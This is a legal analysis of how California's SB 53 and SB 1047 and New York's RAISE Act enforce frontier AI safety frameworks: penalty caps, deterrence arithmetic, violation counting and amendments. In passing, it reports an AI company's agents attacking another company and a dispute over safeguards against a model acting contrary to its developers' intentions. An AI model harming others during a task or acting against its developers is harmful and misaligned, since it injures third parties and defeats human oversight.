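Neither enacted law expressly lets the AG seek an injunction. SB 53 mentions injunctions only in its whistleblower provisions, which let an employee ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation.

The AG's inability to get an injunction matters most when a breach is ongoing. If a company refuses to publish a framework, the AG can win a penalty, but the company can pay it without publishing one. The AG's next step under the act would be to sue for another penalty. A company could agree to publish the document in a settlement, but its willingness to do so depends on how much it fears losing.

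SB 53's duties are cumulative and do not limit remedies under existing law, and New York's amended act has a similar clause. An attorney general who wants a court to order changes at a company can therefore sue under a more general statute that allows injunctions.

### A vague framework kept and a strict one broken

Failure to follow a framework is the breach that depends most on the company's own choices. A large developer's 2026 framework might cover all ten topics in general terms and, on biological weapons, commit the company to considering relevant test results before each release. Staff who ran a test that took an afternoon, discussed the results at a meeting and released the model would have followed that framework.

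For 2027 the developer publishes a much stricter framework. It promises that an outside laboratory will spend 14 days testing whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and that the developer will not release a model until the laboratory reports. In March a rival launches a competing product, and the developer releases its own model after the laboratory has had six days to test it.

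Only the March 2027 release breaks section 22757.15. To prove the violation, the AG needs the published framework and evidence of when the model was released and when the laboratory got access. It doesn't matter whether the model is dangerous, or that the developer tested it for six days after testing its predecessor for an afternoon. Good faith is no defence either, because SB 53's exception for false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds does not cover departures from a framework. The developer's motives could therefore affect only the size of the penalty.

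To sue over the 2026 framework, the AG would have to argue that it did not comply because a promise to consider test results fails to describe how the developer defines dangerous capabilities or decides on safeguards. A court could accept this if the framework only restated the statute's headings. But the ordinary meaning of "approaches" is loose, and a company can truthfully describe a loose approach. New York's requirement of detail gives its AG a better argument. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), describes the combined laws of New York, California and Illinois as a de facto national standard. If companies write a single framework for all three states, New York's wording may govern the frameworks that Californians read.

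The June text of RAISE would have treated the 2026 framework differently. It defined a safety document as one describing "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if the developer carried them out. A court could have found that an afternoon's test was not reasonable protection, even if the developer performed it faithfully.

One objection to these laws is that they reward vague promises. A lawyer advising the developer in 2027 would tell it to replace the 14 days with "adequate time" and the outside laboratory with "qualified evaluators, as appropriate". Each change would reduce the company's legal risk without making anyone safer. A company that makes more commitments gives the AG more to sue over. The size of the fine limits this effect, since $1 million per violation is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But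 a lawsuit over a broken safety promise also damages a company's reputation, and the company can reduce that risk at no expense by drafting vaguely.

Another problem is that developers can amend their frameworks. In March 2027 the developer could have rewritten its framework on the sixth day, cut the testing period to five days and released the model. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material modification to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this would let a company release a model under a framework it has not yet published. The AG would answer that the act requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the old one applies until the new one is published. That seems the better reading, but the text does not settle the question. Even on that reading, the developer could publish the weaker framework and release the model the same day.

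### The reply from "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the approach behind SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 responds by trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. On this view, the act is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and even a vague framework counts as evidence because legislators can compare it with a competitor's detailed one and decide whether to require more.

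The legislature gave much the same explanation in its findings, which state that it intends to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The choice also avoids a problem Anthropic raised in 2024, that officials would have to judge the quality of safety tests while the science was unsettled. An attorney general needs much less expertise to compare a company's promise with its conduct than to prove that a model's risk was unreasonable.

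The reply is weaker on verification, because SB 53 requires no outside audit and the AG has no routine access to redacted passages. A company must report how far it involved outside evaluators, but it does not have to involve any. MultiState notes that the California working group whose report inspired SB 53 had recommended third-party audits. Without them, the state relies mainly on employees, subpoenas and the company's own disclosures to learn that a company has departed from its framework, so a company that quietly cut the laboratory's 14 days to six might never face a suit.

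Ziosi and colleagues treat these questions as open. They list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the act, and they write that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Two members of the writing group have close ties to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report that first set out "trust but verify" and has since moved to Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services. These ties make Ziosi and colleagues' report a good guide to what the law's designers intended, but whether the approach works is a separate question. The best test would be to compare companies' frameworks from before and after January 2026 and see whether their promises became vaguer.

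### Alleged breaches of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any breach, saying the safeguards were necessary only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone over long periods. It described the framework's wording as ambiguous.

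The accusation is one group's reading of OpenAI's documents and does not establish a violation, but it shows how a company might defend itself in a suit over its framework. If a court agreed that the wording was ambiguous, it would have to decide which side benefits. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and the AG could ask the court to treat a framework the same way. OpenAI could answer that a court should not penalize a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, but that requirement applies to the statute, not to the documents companies write under it.

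Accounts of state AI enforcement from late November 2026 mention no suit under section 22757.15. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on another company, but he relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The legal directory Legal 500 reports in *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) that state attorneys general have generally used broad consumer protection laws in AI cases.

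The absence of suits under SB 53 is weak evidence that companies are complying. The act had been in force for less than 11 months, and its incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many the state has received. Bonta's office was also still building its expertise when the act passed. *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025), from the law firm Jenner & Block, reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the AG must do the same for whistleblower reports.

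### New York's enforcement unit

New York's AG, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the amended RAISE Act takes effect. According to Crowell & Moring, the unit sits in the office's Economic Justice Division, works closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology and will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also enforce other laws, including those on chatbots and data security, draft policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. Legal 500 believes it is the first state enforcement team in the country to work solely on AI, and reported in late November that the AG was still hiring lawyers for it.

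The ASSET Unit will depend on another agency for much of its information. The June text would have had developers send their incident reports and redacted safety documents to the AG, but under the amended act, incident reports go to the Department of Financial Services. The department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which runs the act, has already opened an online portal, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT must consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the AG but does not have to do so.

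Employees could fill some of the gap. Legal 500 reports that in September 2026 James's office urged AI industry workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. Those who respond would have to rely on other laws for protection. According to MultiState, Assemblymember Bores dropped the RAISE Act's whistleblower section because his office believed New York's labor law already covered most of the same conduct.

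## Penalties set as a share of training cost

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cap fines at fixed dollar amounts, but SB 1047 tied the cap to training cost. Under section 22606 of the version that passed, which Governor Newsom vetoed, a court could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later one. The August 2024 amendments restricted this fine to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent danger, but kept the formula.

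### From development cost to compute cost

The percentages stayed the same from February to August 2024, but the cost they applied to changed once. Wiener's original bill capped the penalty at 10% or 30% of "the cost, excluding labor cost, to develop the covered model". The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept those words but deleted a clause making defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, which would have let the AG collect a whole fine from any one of them.

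The California Legislature's 5 June text of the bill replaces development cost with the cost of "the quantity of computing power used to train the covered model", at average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. The text that went to the governor has the same wording.

The bill never defined development cost, which would presumably have included data, equipment, electricity, failed experiments and the computing for the final model. If a developer spent $100 million on the final training run, $60 million on experiments, $20 million on data and $50 million on salaries, the February formula would give a base of $180 million, excluding salaries, and a first-violation cap of $18 million. The June formula would give a base of $100 million and a cap of $10 million, assuming that the experiments do not count as training the covered model. The change could have raised the cap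 for a company with its own data centres, because it may pay much less for computing than a cloud customer would.

The bill's findings do not explain the switch. The most likely reason is consistency, since the same amendments added the $100 million threshold to the definition of a covered model and used almost the same words to describe how computing is valued. Compute cost is also easier to prove in court. Under the February formula, the parties would have had to argue over the company's accounts, including how much of the cost of a shared data centre or dataset to assign to one model.

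The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the 5 June version for its 18 June hearing, but its summary still gives the penalty as a share of development cost without labour, the measure used before the change. Staff probably carried the line over from an earlier analysis, because the 3 July text uses compute cost.

### Working out the fine

A covered model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million in computing, so the cap on its developer's penalty would have been at least about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The caps would have been $50 million and $150 million for a $500 million training run, and $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion run.

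Someone would have had to calculate the cost of the training run before applying the percentage. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations on chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second. The run takes about 139 million chip-hours. At an average cloud price of $3.60 per chip-hour, the compute costs $500 million and the first cap is $50 million. At $2.70 per chip-hour, the compute costs $375 million and the cap is $37.5 million.

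The bill did not specify which price to use. Cloud companies charge less for long commitments than for short rentals, and prices vary with the chip. An AG could have argued for list prices and a developer for the discounted rates that large customers negotiate. In this example, $12.5 million would have depended on the choice, enough to make the dispute worth litigating.

To decide whether a model was covered, the bill used the training cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer" at the start of training, but the penalty clause left out those words. The AG would presumably have proposed a figure in court, the developer would have disputed it, and the judge would have decided. The developer's own estimate would have been the obvious starting point. A developer that had estimated $500 million before training would have struggled to argue for $375 million once it was sued.

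That gives a developer a reason to estimate low from the beginning. The incentive is greatest near the threshold. At the prices above, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations costs about $100 million or $75 million, depending on which price is used, and at the lower figure it falls outside the bill. A court could have used the word "reasonably" to reject an indefensible estimate, but a developer could have defended quite a wide range.

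The bill required data-centre operators to check customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to keep records of those checks for seven years. The AG could have checked some of the developer's account against these records if the developer had rented its computing, but would have had no outside supplier's records to use if it had trained on its own machines.

The formula was also unclear for companies that build on other people's models. A company that spent $30 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $400 million to train could become the developer of a new covered model. The cap for a first violation would be $3 million if only the company's own computing counted, and $43 million if the original training counted too. The lower cap seems to be the better reading, because the bill's definition of "developer" treats fine-tuning of that size as the initial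 training of a covered model.

The amount also depended on how a court counted violations. In the earlier example, a developer releases a $200 million model without running its promised tests, which breaks at least three duties. If a court counts one violation, the cap is $20 million. If it counts three, and the second and third are "subsequent", each of those adds $60 million and the cap is $140 million. "Subsequent" more naturally describes a breach that comes after an earlier one, perhaps after a court has ruled on it. But the bill capped the total for "related violations" by cluster operators and auditors at $10 million and set no such limit for developers, so an AG could have argued that the legislature meant developers' fines to add up.

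### The case for a percentage

A flat fine of $10 million is a tenth of the compute cost of a $100 million model and a hundredth of the compute cost of a $1 billion one. If developers keep spending more on each generation of models, a legislature has to raise a flat fine every few years to keep it in proportion to compute cost, while a fine set as a percentage of that cost rises automatically.

For cluster operators, SB 1047 instead set flat fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, within the $10 million total. The bill adjusted its $100 million and $500 million thresholds for inflation every year from 2026, but section 22606 did not adjust these fines, so their real value would have fallen.

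The percentage also fitted the bill's theory of risk. Committee staff wrote in June that SB 1047 rested on the idea that advanced models become inherently dangerous once their training uses enough computing. If that theory is right, and more computing generally makes a model more capable and so able to do more damage, a developer that trains a larger model should face a larger penalty for neglecting its duties.

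A share of revenue was the obvious alternative, but it has its own problems. A developer that has not started selling its model has little or no revenue, even though its weights may already have been stolen or it may have a dangerous internal system. If a conglomerate earns most of its money from advertising or cloud services, the court would have to choose between the whole group's revenue and the hard-to-measure revenue of one model. Compute cost is tied to a particular model and exists from the day training ends. SB 53 later used revenue to decide which developers count as large, but not to set the fine.

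### What the formula leaves out

Training cost is a poor guide to the harm a violation causes. The cap for a first violation would have been about $10 million for a $100 million model that contributed to $5 billion of damage, but $100 million for a $1 billion model that injured one person. Judges could not have exceeded the cap in the first case. They could have gone below it in the second, but section 22606, unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, did not direct them to consider how serious the violation was.

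SB 1047's fines did not depend on the size of the harm, but the bill partly made up for this by also letting the Attorney General seek damages, which do. This helps less when there is no harm to compensate or when the damages exceed what the developer can pay.

The formula also ignores what the developer gained. Two developers that each spend $500 million on training would both face a cap of $50 million for a first violation. One might sell access to its model and take in $3 billion in the first year, while the other is a nonprofit that publishes its weights for free and earns nothing from them. The seller might risk a penalty of less than 2% of a year's revenue to launch a few weeks ahead of a rival. The nonprofit would have to raise the money from its donors.

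The nonprofit should not necessarily pay less. A dangerous model is just as dangerous when its maker earns nothing from it, and a developer that has published its weights cannot take them back. The bill's definition of "person" included any nongovernmental organisation, so nonprofits had the same duties as companies. A judge could have considered the developer's means when choosing a penalty below the maximum.

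Open-weight developers had a separate reason to worry, because they would have had more ways to incur the fine. SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible for versions that others had fine-tuned, as long as the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations. In June, committee staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of all these versions, citing OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which take a tiny fraction of that computation. The final bill required only reasonable care over these versions, but a developer that publishes its weights still has much less control over what others do with them than one that keeps them on its own servers.

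More efficient training also lowers the maximum fine. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing, its cap falls from $50 million to $25 million, although the model is just as dangerous. The fine would therefore have become less closely tied to the risk it was meant to reflect. The lower cap would hardly have distorted developers' plans, since halving the computing saves $250 million and reduces the possible fine by at most $25 million.

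The 5 June amendments made this weakness worse. They tied the fine to computing and removed a test that had also covered models trained with less computing if developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As a developer became more efficient, it would have faced a smaller fine and then, once its compute cost fell to $100 million, no duties at all. Committee staff did not mention the problem with the fine, but they noted that if models became cheaper to train and still proved dangerous, the legislature might have to lower the $100 million threshold itself, because the agency that could update the computing thresholds had no power over the dollar one.

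### Did opponents attack the formula?

It is not clear that any opponent of SB 1047 raised these weaknesses. The best-documented objections were about other parts of the bill. Anthropic complained of large penalties in its letter of 23 July 2024, but its argument was about when the state could seek them. Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill as a whole.

The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argued that developers might be liable for downstream uses they could not control, and that this would discourage them from releasing models openly. It wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. This objection to holding open-weight developers responsible applies whatever the size of the fine. The committee responded by narrowing the duty to build in a shutdown so that it excluded copies outside the developer's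 control, but it did not change the penalty formula.

The legislature changed the formula's base in June and added the harm requirement in August, but it never lowered the percentages or replaced them with a fixed sum. According to Foley, Newsom vetoed the bill because of its choice of which models to cover. The bill used computing both to make that choice and to set the fine, but objecting to the first use is different from objecting to the second. The percentage formula therefore failed along with the bill, and there is little evidence that objections to the formula itself were the reason.

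### Percentages in the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act may have started with the same idea. According to an unconfirmed report, the version that Assemblymember Bores introduced in March 2025 capped penalties at 5% of compute cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953*, the Senate version as introduced, defines "compute cost", but this doesn't confirm the report. A percentage penalty would need that definition, but so would a dollar threshold for coverage, such as the $100 million threshold in the act as passed.

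When both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025, the penalties were fixed sums of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, depending on severity, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). If the introduced bill did use percentages, the legislature dropped them in the three months before passage. Governor Hochul later negotiated the fixed sums down (New York Law Journal, 2025).

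The legislature also narrowed the definition of compute cost. The introduced text counted computing "used in training a model", while the New York State Senate text that passed counts only "the final training run". This settled whether abandoned runs and experiments belong in the total, which SB 1047 had left unclear. It also lowered the total for any developer that spends heavily on trials before the run that produces its model.

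New York's fixed sums of $10 million and $30 million equal what SB 1047's percentages yield at $100 million, the cost threshold in both bills. This does not show that New York's drafters started from California's formula, since they may have just preferred round numbers. If their own formula used 5% and 15%, as reported, it would have produced penalties of $5 million and $15 million at the threshold. The fixed sums would then have doubled the penalty for the smallest covered models and reduced it for the largest.

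The table gives the maximum penalty for a first violation and then for a later one.

| Compute cost of the model | SB 1047 (10% and 30%) | RAISE as introduced, if the report is right (5% and 15%) | RAISE as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million; $30 million | $5 million; $15 million | $10 million; $30 million |
| $200 million | $20 million; $60 million | $10 million; $30 million | $10 million; $30 million |
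| $500 million | $50 million; $150 million | $25 million; $75 million | $10 million; $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million; $300 million | $50 million; $150 million | $10 million; $30 million |

A fixed sum does have the advantage that it does not fall as training gets cheaper. According to Willkie, the act as passed also treated a model made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing frontier model, as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. SB 1047's 10% limit would have capped the first fine for a $6 million distilled model at $600,000. Under the fixed sum, a large developer that released such a model in breach of the act could have owed up to $10 million, more than the model cost to train.

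## Flat fines per violation

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, whatever the model cost to train. In the summer of 2025, an earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for some repeat violations, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with caps of $10 million and $30 million.

### The tiers in SB 53

The 8 July 2025 text of SB 53 set separate penalties for ordinary violations and "willful or reckless" ones, but left the amounts blank. For its 16 July hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, with Wiener's agreement, filled in the amounts and sorted violations into tiers. The tier depended on whether the developer knowingly committed the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

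The lowest tier covered harmless mistakes, such as publishing a report late. The fine could not exceed $10,000, and a developer paid nothing for a first violation if it corrected the mistake within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general (AG). The fine was up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both. For a violation that was both, the cap was $1 million, or $10 million if the developer had already committed a knowing and dangerous violation. A California Legislature staff analysis of the amended bill gives the same range, $10,000 to $10 million.

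Assembly floor amendments, published by 5 September, replaced the tiers with a single cap. Section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code now sets the penalty at "an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation. The table compares the two schemes for a large developer.

| Violation | Cap in the July amendments | Cap as signed |
|---|---|---|
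| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000; nothing if the developer cures a first violation within 30 days | $1 million |
| Unknowing, material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, no material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The September change lowered the cap only for repeated violations that were both knowing and dangerous. It raised the cap tenfold or a hundredfold for the three mildest kinds. The signed law also covers fewer violations, because section 22757.15 applies only to the four breaches it lists, while the July tiers applied to any violation by a large developer.

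The developer in the earlier example knowingly broke its promise of 14 days of outside testing by releasing its model after six, but the AG might not be able to prove that the early release created a material risk. In that case, the July tiers would have capped the fine at $100,000. Under the signed law, the fine can reach $1 million and the AG doesn't have to prove danger or knowledge, although a judge weighing severity would probably ask about both.

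### Who wanted the tiers gone

In its analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cut from $10 million to $1 million among several amendments made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener told members at that hearing that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration" on the floor amendments, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also attributed them to negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, linked the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. These accounts explain the amendments as a package, without identifying who wanted a lower fine.

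After the change, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote to the committee that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive and might punish developers who had acted in good faith. They also repeated an earlier request for at least 60 days to correct a violation.

The July tiers had largely met that complaint. A developer that published a report late by mistake would have risked at most $10,000, and nothing if it published the report within 30 days of the AG's notice. The September text removed this protection and lowered a cap that no paperwork error could have reached. If the trade associations shaped the penalty clause, the changes worked against them. The governor's office or a large developer may instead have cared more about the $10 million figure, which would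 have been awkward for a company to oppose in public because it applied only to knowing and dangerous repeat offenders. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

There was also a reasonable case for a single cap. Under the tiers, the AG had to prove what the company knew, or how much danger it had created, before a court could impose more than $10,000. Both are expensive to prove, and the company holds most of the evidence. A single cap lets the judge weigh both in deciding how severe the violation was. The legislature could have kept that simplicity with a cap of $10 million.

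### New York's cut from $10 million to $1 million

In New York, Governor Hochul negotiated the legislature's caps down by 90% before signing the bill in December 2025. The March 2026 amendment set them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation. California does not triple its cap for repeat violations.

The governor publicly argued for matching California. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, quotes her as saying that the law created "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states. Andrews also reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final act and said it was good to have similar laws in two large states.

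Uniformity is a good argument for common duties but a much weaker one for common fines. Common duties let a company write one safety document and report incidents on similar terms in both states. But a company that obeys both laws pays no fine in either, so a higher cap in New York would not have added to its compliance costs. The caps differ anyway, since the fine for a second violation can be three times as high in New York as in California.

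A better defence of the cut is that the amendment also removed the ban on risky releases. A $10 million fine is small for breaking that ban but large for publishing a document late. However, the lower cap also applies to a developer that abandons its own framework to release a dangerous model, and the cut is harder to justify in that case.

In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest" and noted that, after the amendments, New York's law went no further in substance than California's.

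### When a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. If the company gains G from the breach and has a probability p of paying a fine F, its expected fine is p × F. The fine therefore deters the company only if F is greater than G / p. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968).

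Suppose releasing the model after 6 days of testing instead of 14 gains the developer $2.5 million in profit for each of the eight days saved, or $20 million in total. If the chance of a fine is one half, the fine has to exceed $40 million to make the early release unprofitable on average.

One half is a generous estimate, because the AG has to discover the breach, decide to sue and win. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is about 51%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of all three falls to 12.5%, and the fine has to exceed $160 million.

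The table applies the condition to one violation with a gain of $20 million. The SB 1047 row assumes a training run that used $400 million of computing power.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine if p is one half | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE as amended, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | No chance is high enough |
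| RAISE as amended, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE as passed, first violation | $10 million | $5 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE as passed, later violation | $30 million | $15 million | More than 67% |
| SB 1047, first violation at 10% | $40 million | $20 million | More than 50% |

SB 1047's fine only breaks even in this example, and the version that passed would have done worse than the table suggests because of its harm condition. Suppose that one early release in 50 causes harm or an imminent risk. The chance of a fine is then one half of 2%, or 1%, and the expected fine is $400,000, which is less than SB 53's $500,000. The two are equal when one release in 40 causes harm or imminent risk. For breaches that rarely hurt anyone, a $1 million fine without a harm condition can therefore deter more than a $40 million fine with one.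 (SB 1047 would also have let the AG seek damages and injunctions, which this comparison leaves out.)

If a company has an even chance of being fined, SB 53's $1 million fine deters breaches that would gain it less than $500,000. That probably includes most paperwork breaches, since not publishing a transparency report saves only some staff time. The fine is too small when breaking a promise brings a product to market sooner, and those breaches are the most likely to involve a safety test.

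Raising SB 53's cap would give developers a stronger reason to keep their frameworks vague. New York limits this problem by requiring detail, so a high cap would have been less risky there than in California, but New York gave it up.

### How many violations?

The deterrence table assumes one violation, but the number of violations can matter as much as the cap. Forty violations at $1 million each would bring SB 53's maximum to $40 million, the same as SB 1047's in the example. New York would reach $40 million with 14 violations, one at $1 million and 13 at $3 million, if a court treated all but the first as "subsequent".

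Neither act's penalty section explains how to count violations. California's sets a maximum "per violation". New York's, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, distinguishes a first violation from later ones.

Three of the four breaches suggest their own unit. A developer can fail to publish a document, make a false statement or fail to report an incident, and a court can count documents, statements and incidents. The fourth breach, failing to comply with a framework, has no obvious unit. The developer that released its model after six days could face several counts:

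- one violation, because it failed to comply with one framework, for a maximum of $1 million in California
- two violations, because it broke its promise of 14 days and its promise to wait for the laboratory's report, for a maximum of $2 million
- eight violations, one for each day on which it sold the model before the testing period ended, for a maximum of $8 million

If the laboratory never finished the tests, counting by the day would produce 365 violations in a year and a maximum of $365 million.

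Courts in New York seem unlikely to count each day of a breach as a separate violation. The amended act sets a $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing ownership disclosure, but the AG's section has no such wording, which suggests that the drafters wrote a daily penalty only where they wanted one. California's clause doesn't mention days either, and the phrase "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" most naturally describes one failure for each model that a developer releases in breach. An AG could still argue for counting each broken promise, since ignoring five safeguards is worse than ignoring one. The company would reply that the judge can account for this by setting a higher fine within the cap.

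California courts have had to decide what counts as a violation before. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the state sued door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers under a false advertising law that capped penalties per violation without defining the term. The California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the sellers' misrepresentations, rather than one for each misrepresentation. That approach works with a small cap, such as the $2,500 per violation in California's 2026 suit against OpenAI. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, a false safety statement that 1,000 people read on a company's website would carry a maximum penalty of $1 billion, so a court would almost certainly count violations another way.

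Constitutional limits on excessive fines would also restrain the total penalty if a court counted a very large number of violations. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), a case about free cigarettes, the California Supreme Court compared a penalty with the defendant's culpability, the harm, the penalties under similar laws and the defendant's ability to pay. Ability to pay would not help a company with billions in revenue, but the other factors might if nobody had been hurt.

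Until a court rules on how to count violations, the uncertainty gives the AG some leverage. A company's lawyers can't promise that an early release will cost only $1 million, so they may advise settling. But a clear rule would work better, because a company that expects one violation will treat the fine as trivial, and the AG will have no ruling to cite against it until somebody litigates the point. SB 1047 had limited the total for "related violations" by data-centre operators, so the legislature had an example of a counting rule.

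### The cap and the size of the company

A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer in both states. A company with $500 million in revenue takes in $1 million in about 17 hours, and one with $10 billion does so in less than an hour.

In July 2025 the committee set the revenue threshold for coverage at $100 million a year. The largest fine for one violation was then $10 million, or 10% of the smallest covered company's annual revenue. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million and the largest fine had fallen to $1 million, or 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue.

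The European Union ties its cap to company size. Article 101 of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with $10 billion in turnover could owe up to $300 million, 300 times SB 53's cap for one violation. In the example with a $20 million gain and even odds, the European cap is high enough to deter any company with a turnover above about $1.3 billion.

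The Commission can also impose the fine itself, and a company that objects has to challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, whereas an American attorney general has to go to court first. But the European figure is a maximum too, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

The committee credited the European law, SB 1047 and the report of the governor's working group as inspirations for how SB 53 defines which developers it covers. But California's legislators chose a computing threshold ten times higher than Europe's and did not adopt a turnover-based fine.

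Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The state laws can apply to the same conduct. New York's covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and Wiener told the September hearing that SB 53 applies to companies doing business in California. A developer that breaks a framework it uses nationwide could therefore owe up to $1 million in each of those two states for a first violation. If Illinois allowed the same amount, the total could reach $3 million, still far below the $40 million in the example.

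### Publicity, reputation and private suits

Defenders of small fines can answer that the fine is only part of what a company loses. Deterrence then requires p × (F + R) to be greater than G, where R is the money the company loses through damage to its reputation and business. With a fine of $1 million, a gain of $20 million and a p of 0.5, R has to exceed $39 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is about 0.4% of a year's sales. Losing a few large customers, such as banks or hospitals, could cost that much.

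The governor's working group relied on this mechanism. In a passage that the committee quoted in July, it argued that when companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, departures from best practice become apparent and attract scrutiny. It expected this to make companies compete on safety. Anthropic made a related argument when it supported SB 53 in September, saying that without the law developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. If every large developer has to keep its promises, each one loses less by finishing its tests and so gains less from a breach.

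Private lawsuits could add to R. Neither act lets members of the public sue over a broken framework, although whistleblowers who sue under SB 53 can recover their legal fees, as Latham & Watkins note in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. People injured by a model can still sue for ordinary negligence. A published promise of 14 days of testing, along with proof that the company stopped after six, would be powerful evidence of carelessness. Damages for a serious injury to many people would far exceed $1 million. But because these lawsuits require an injury, they do little to discourage breaches that seem unlikely to cause one.

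Reputation has a similar weakness, because customers can only punish a breach they know about. The September amendments that cut the maximum fine also reduced what the public would learn. They removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and moved assessments of internal-use risks from companies' websites to confidential filings with the Office of Emergency Services. The office's annual summary of incidents will not name the companies involved. The argument that publicity makes up for a small fine would have been stronger for the July text, which required more disclosure and had a larger maximum fine.

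If a breach becomes public, a lawsuit may matter more than the size of the fine. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in February 2026, OpenAI disputed the group's reading, and customers had no court ruling on who was right. A judgment would give them one even if the fine were $50,000. This is probably the best argument for the $1 million cap, but it depends on the attorney general being willing to spend years in court for a small penalty.

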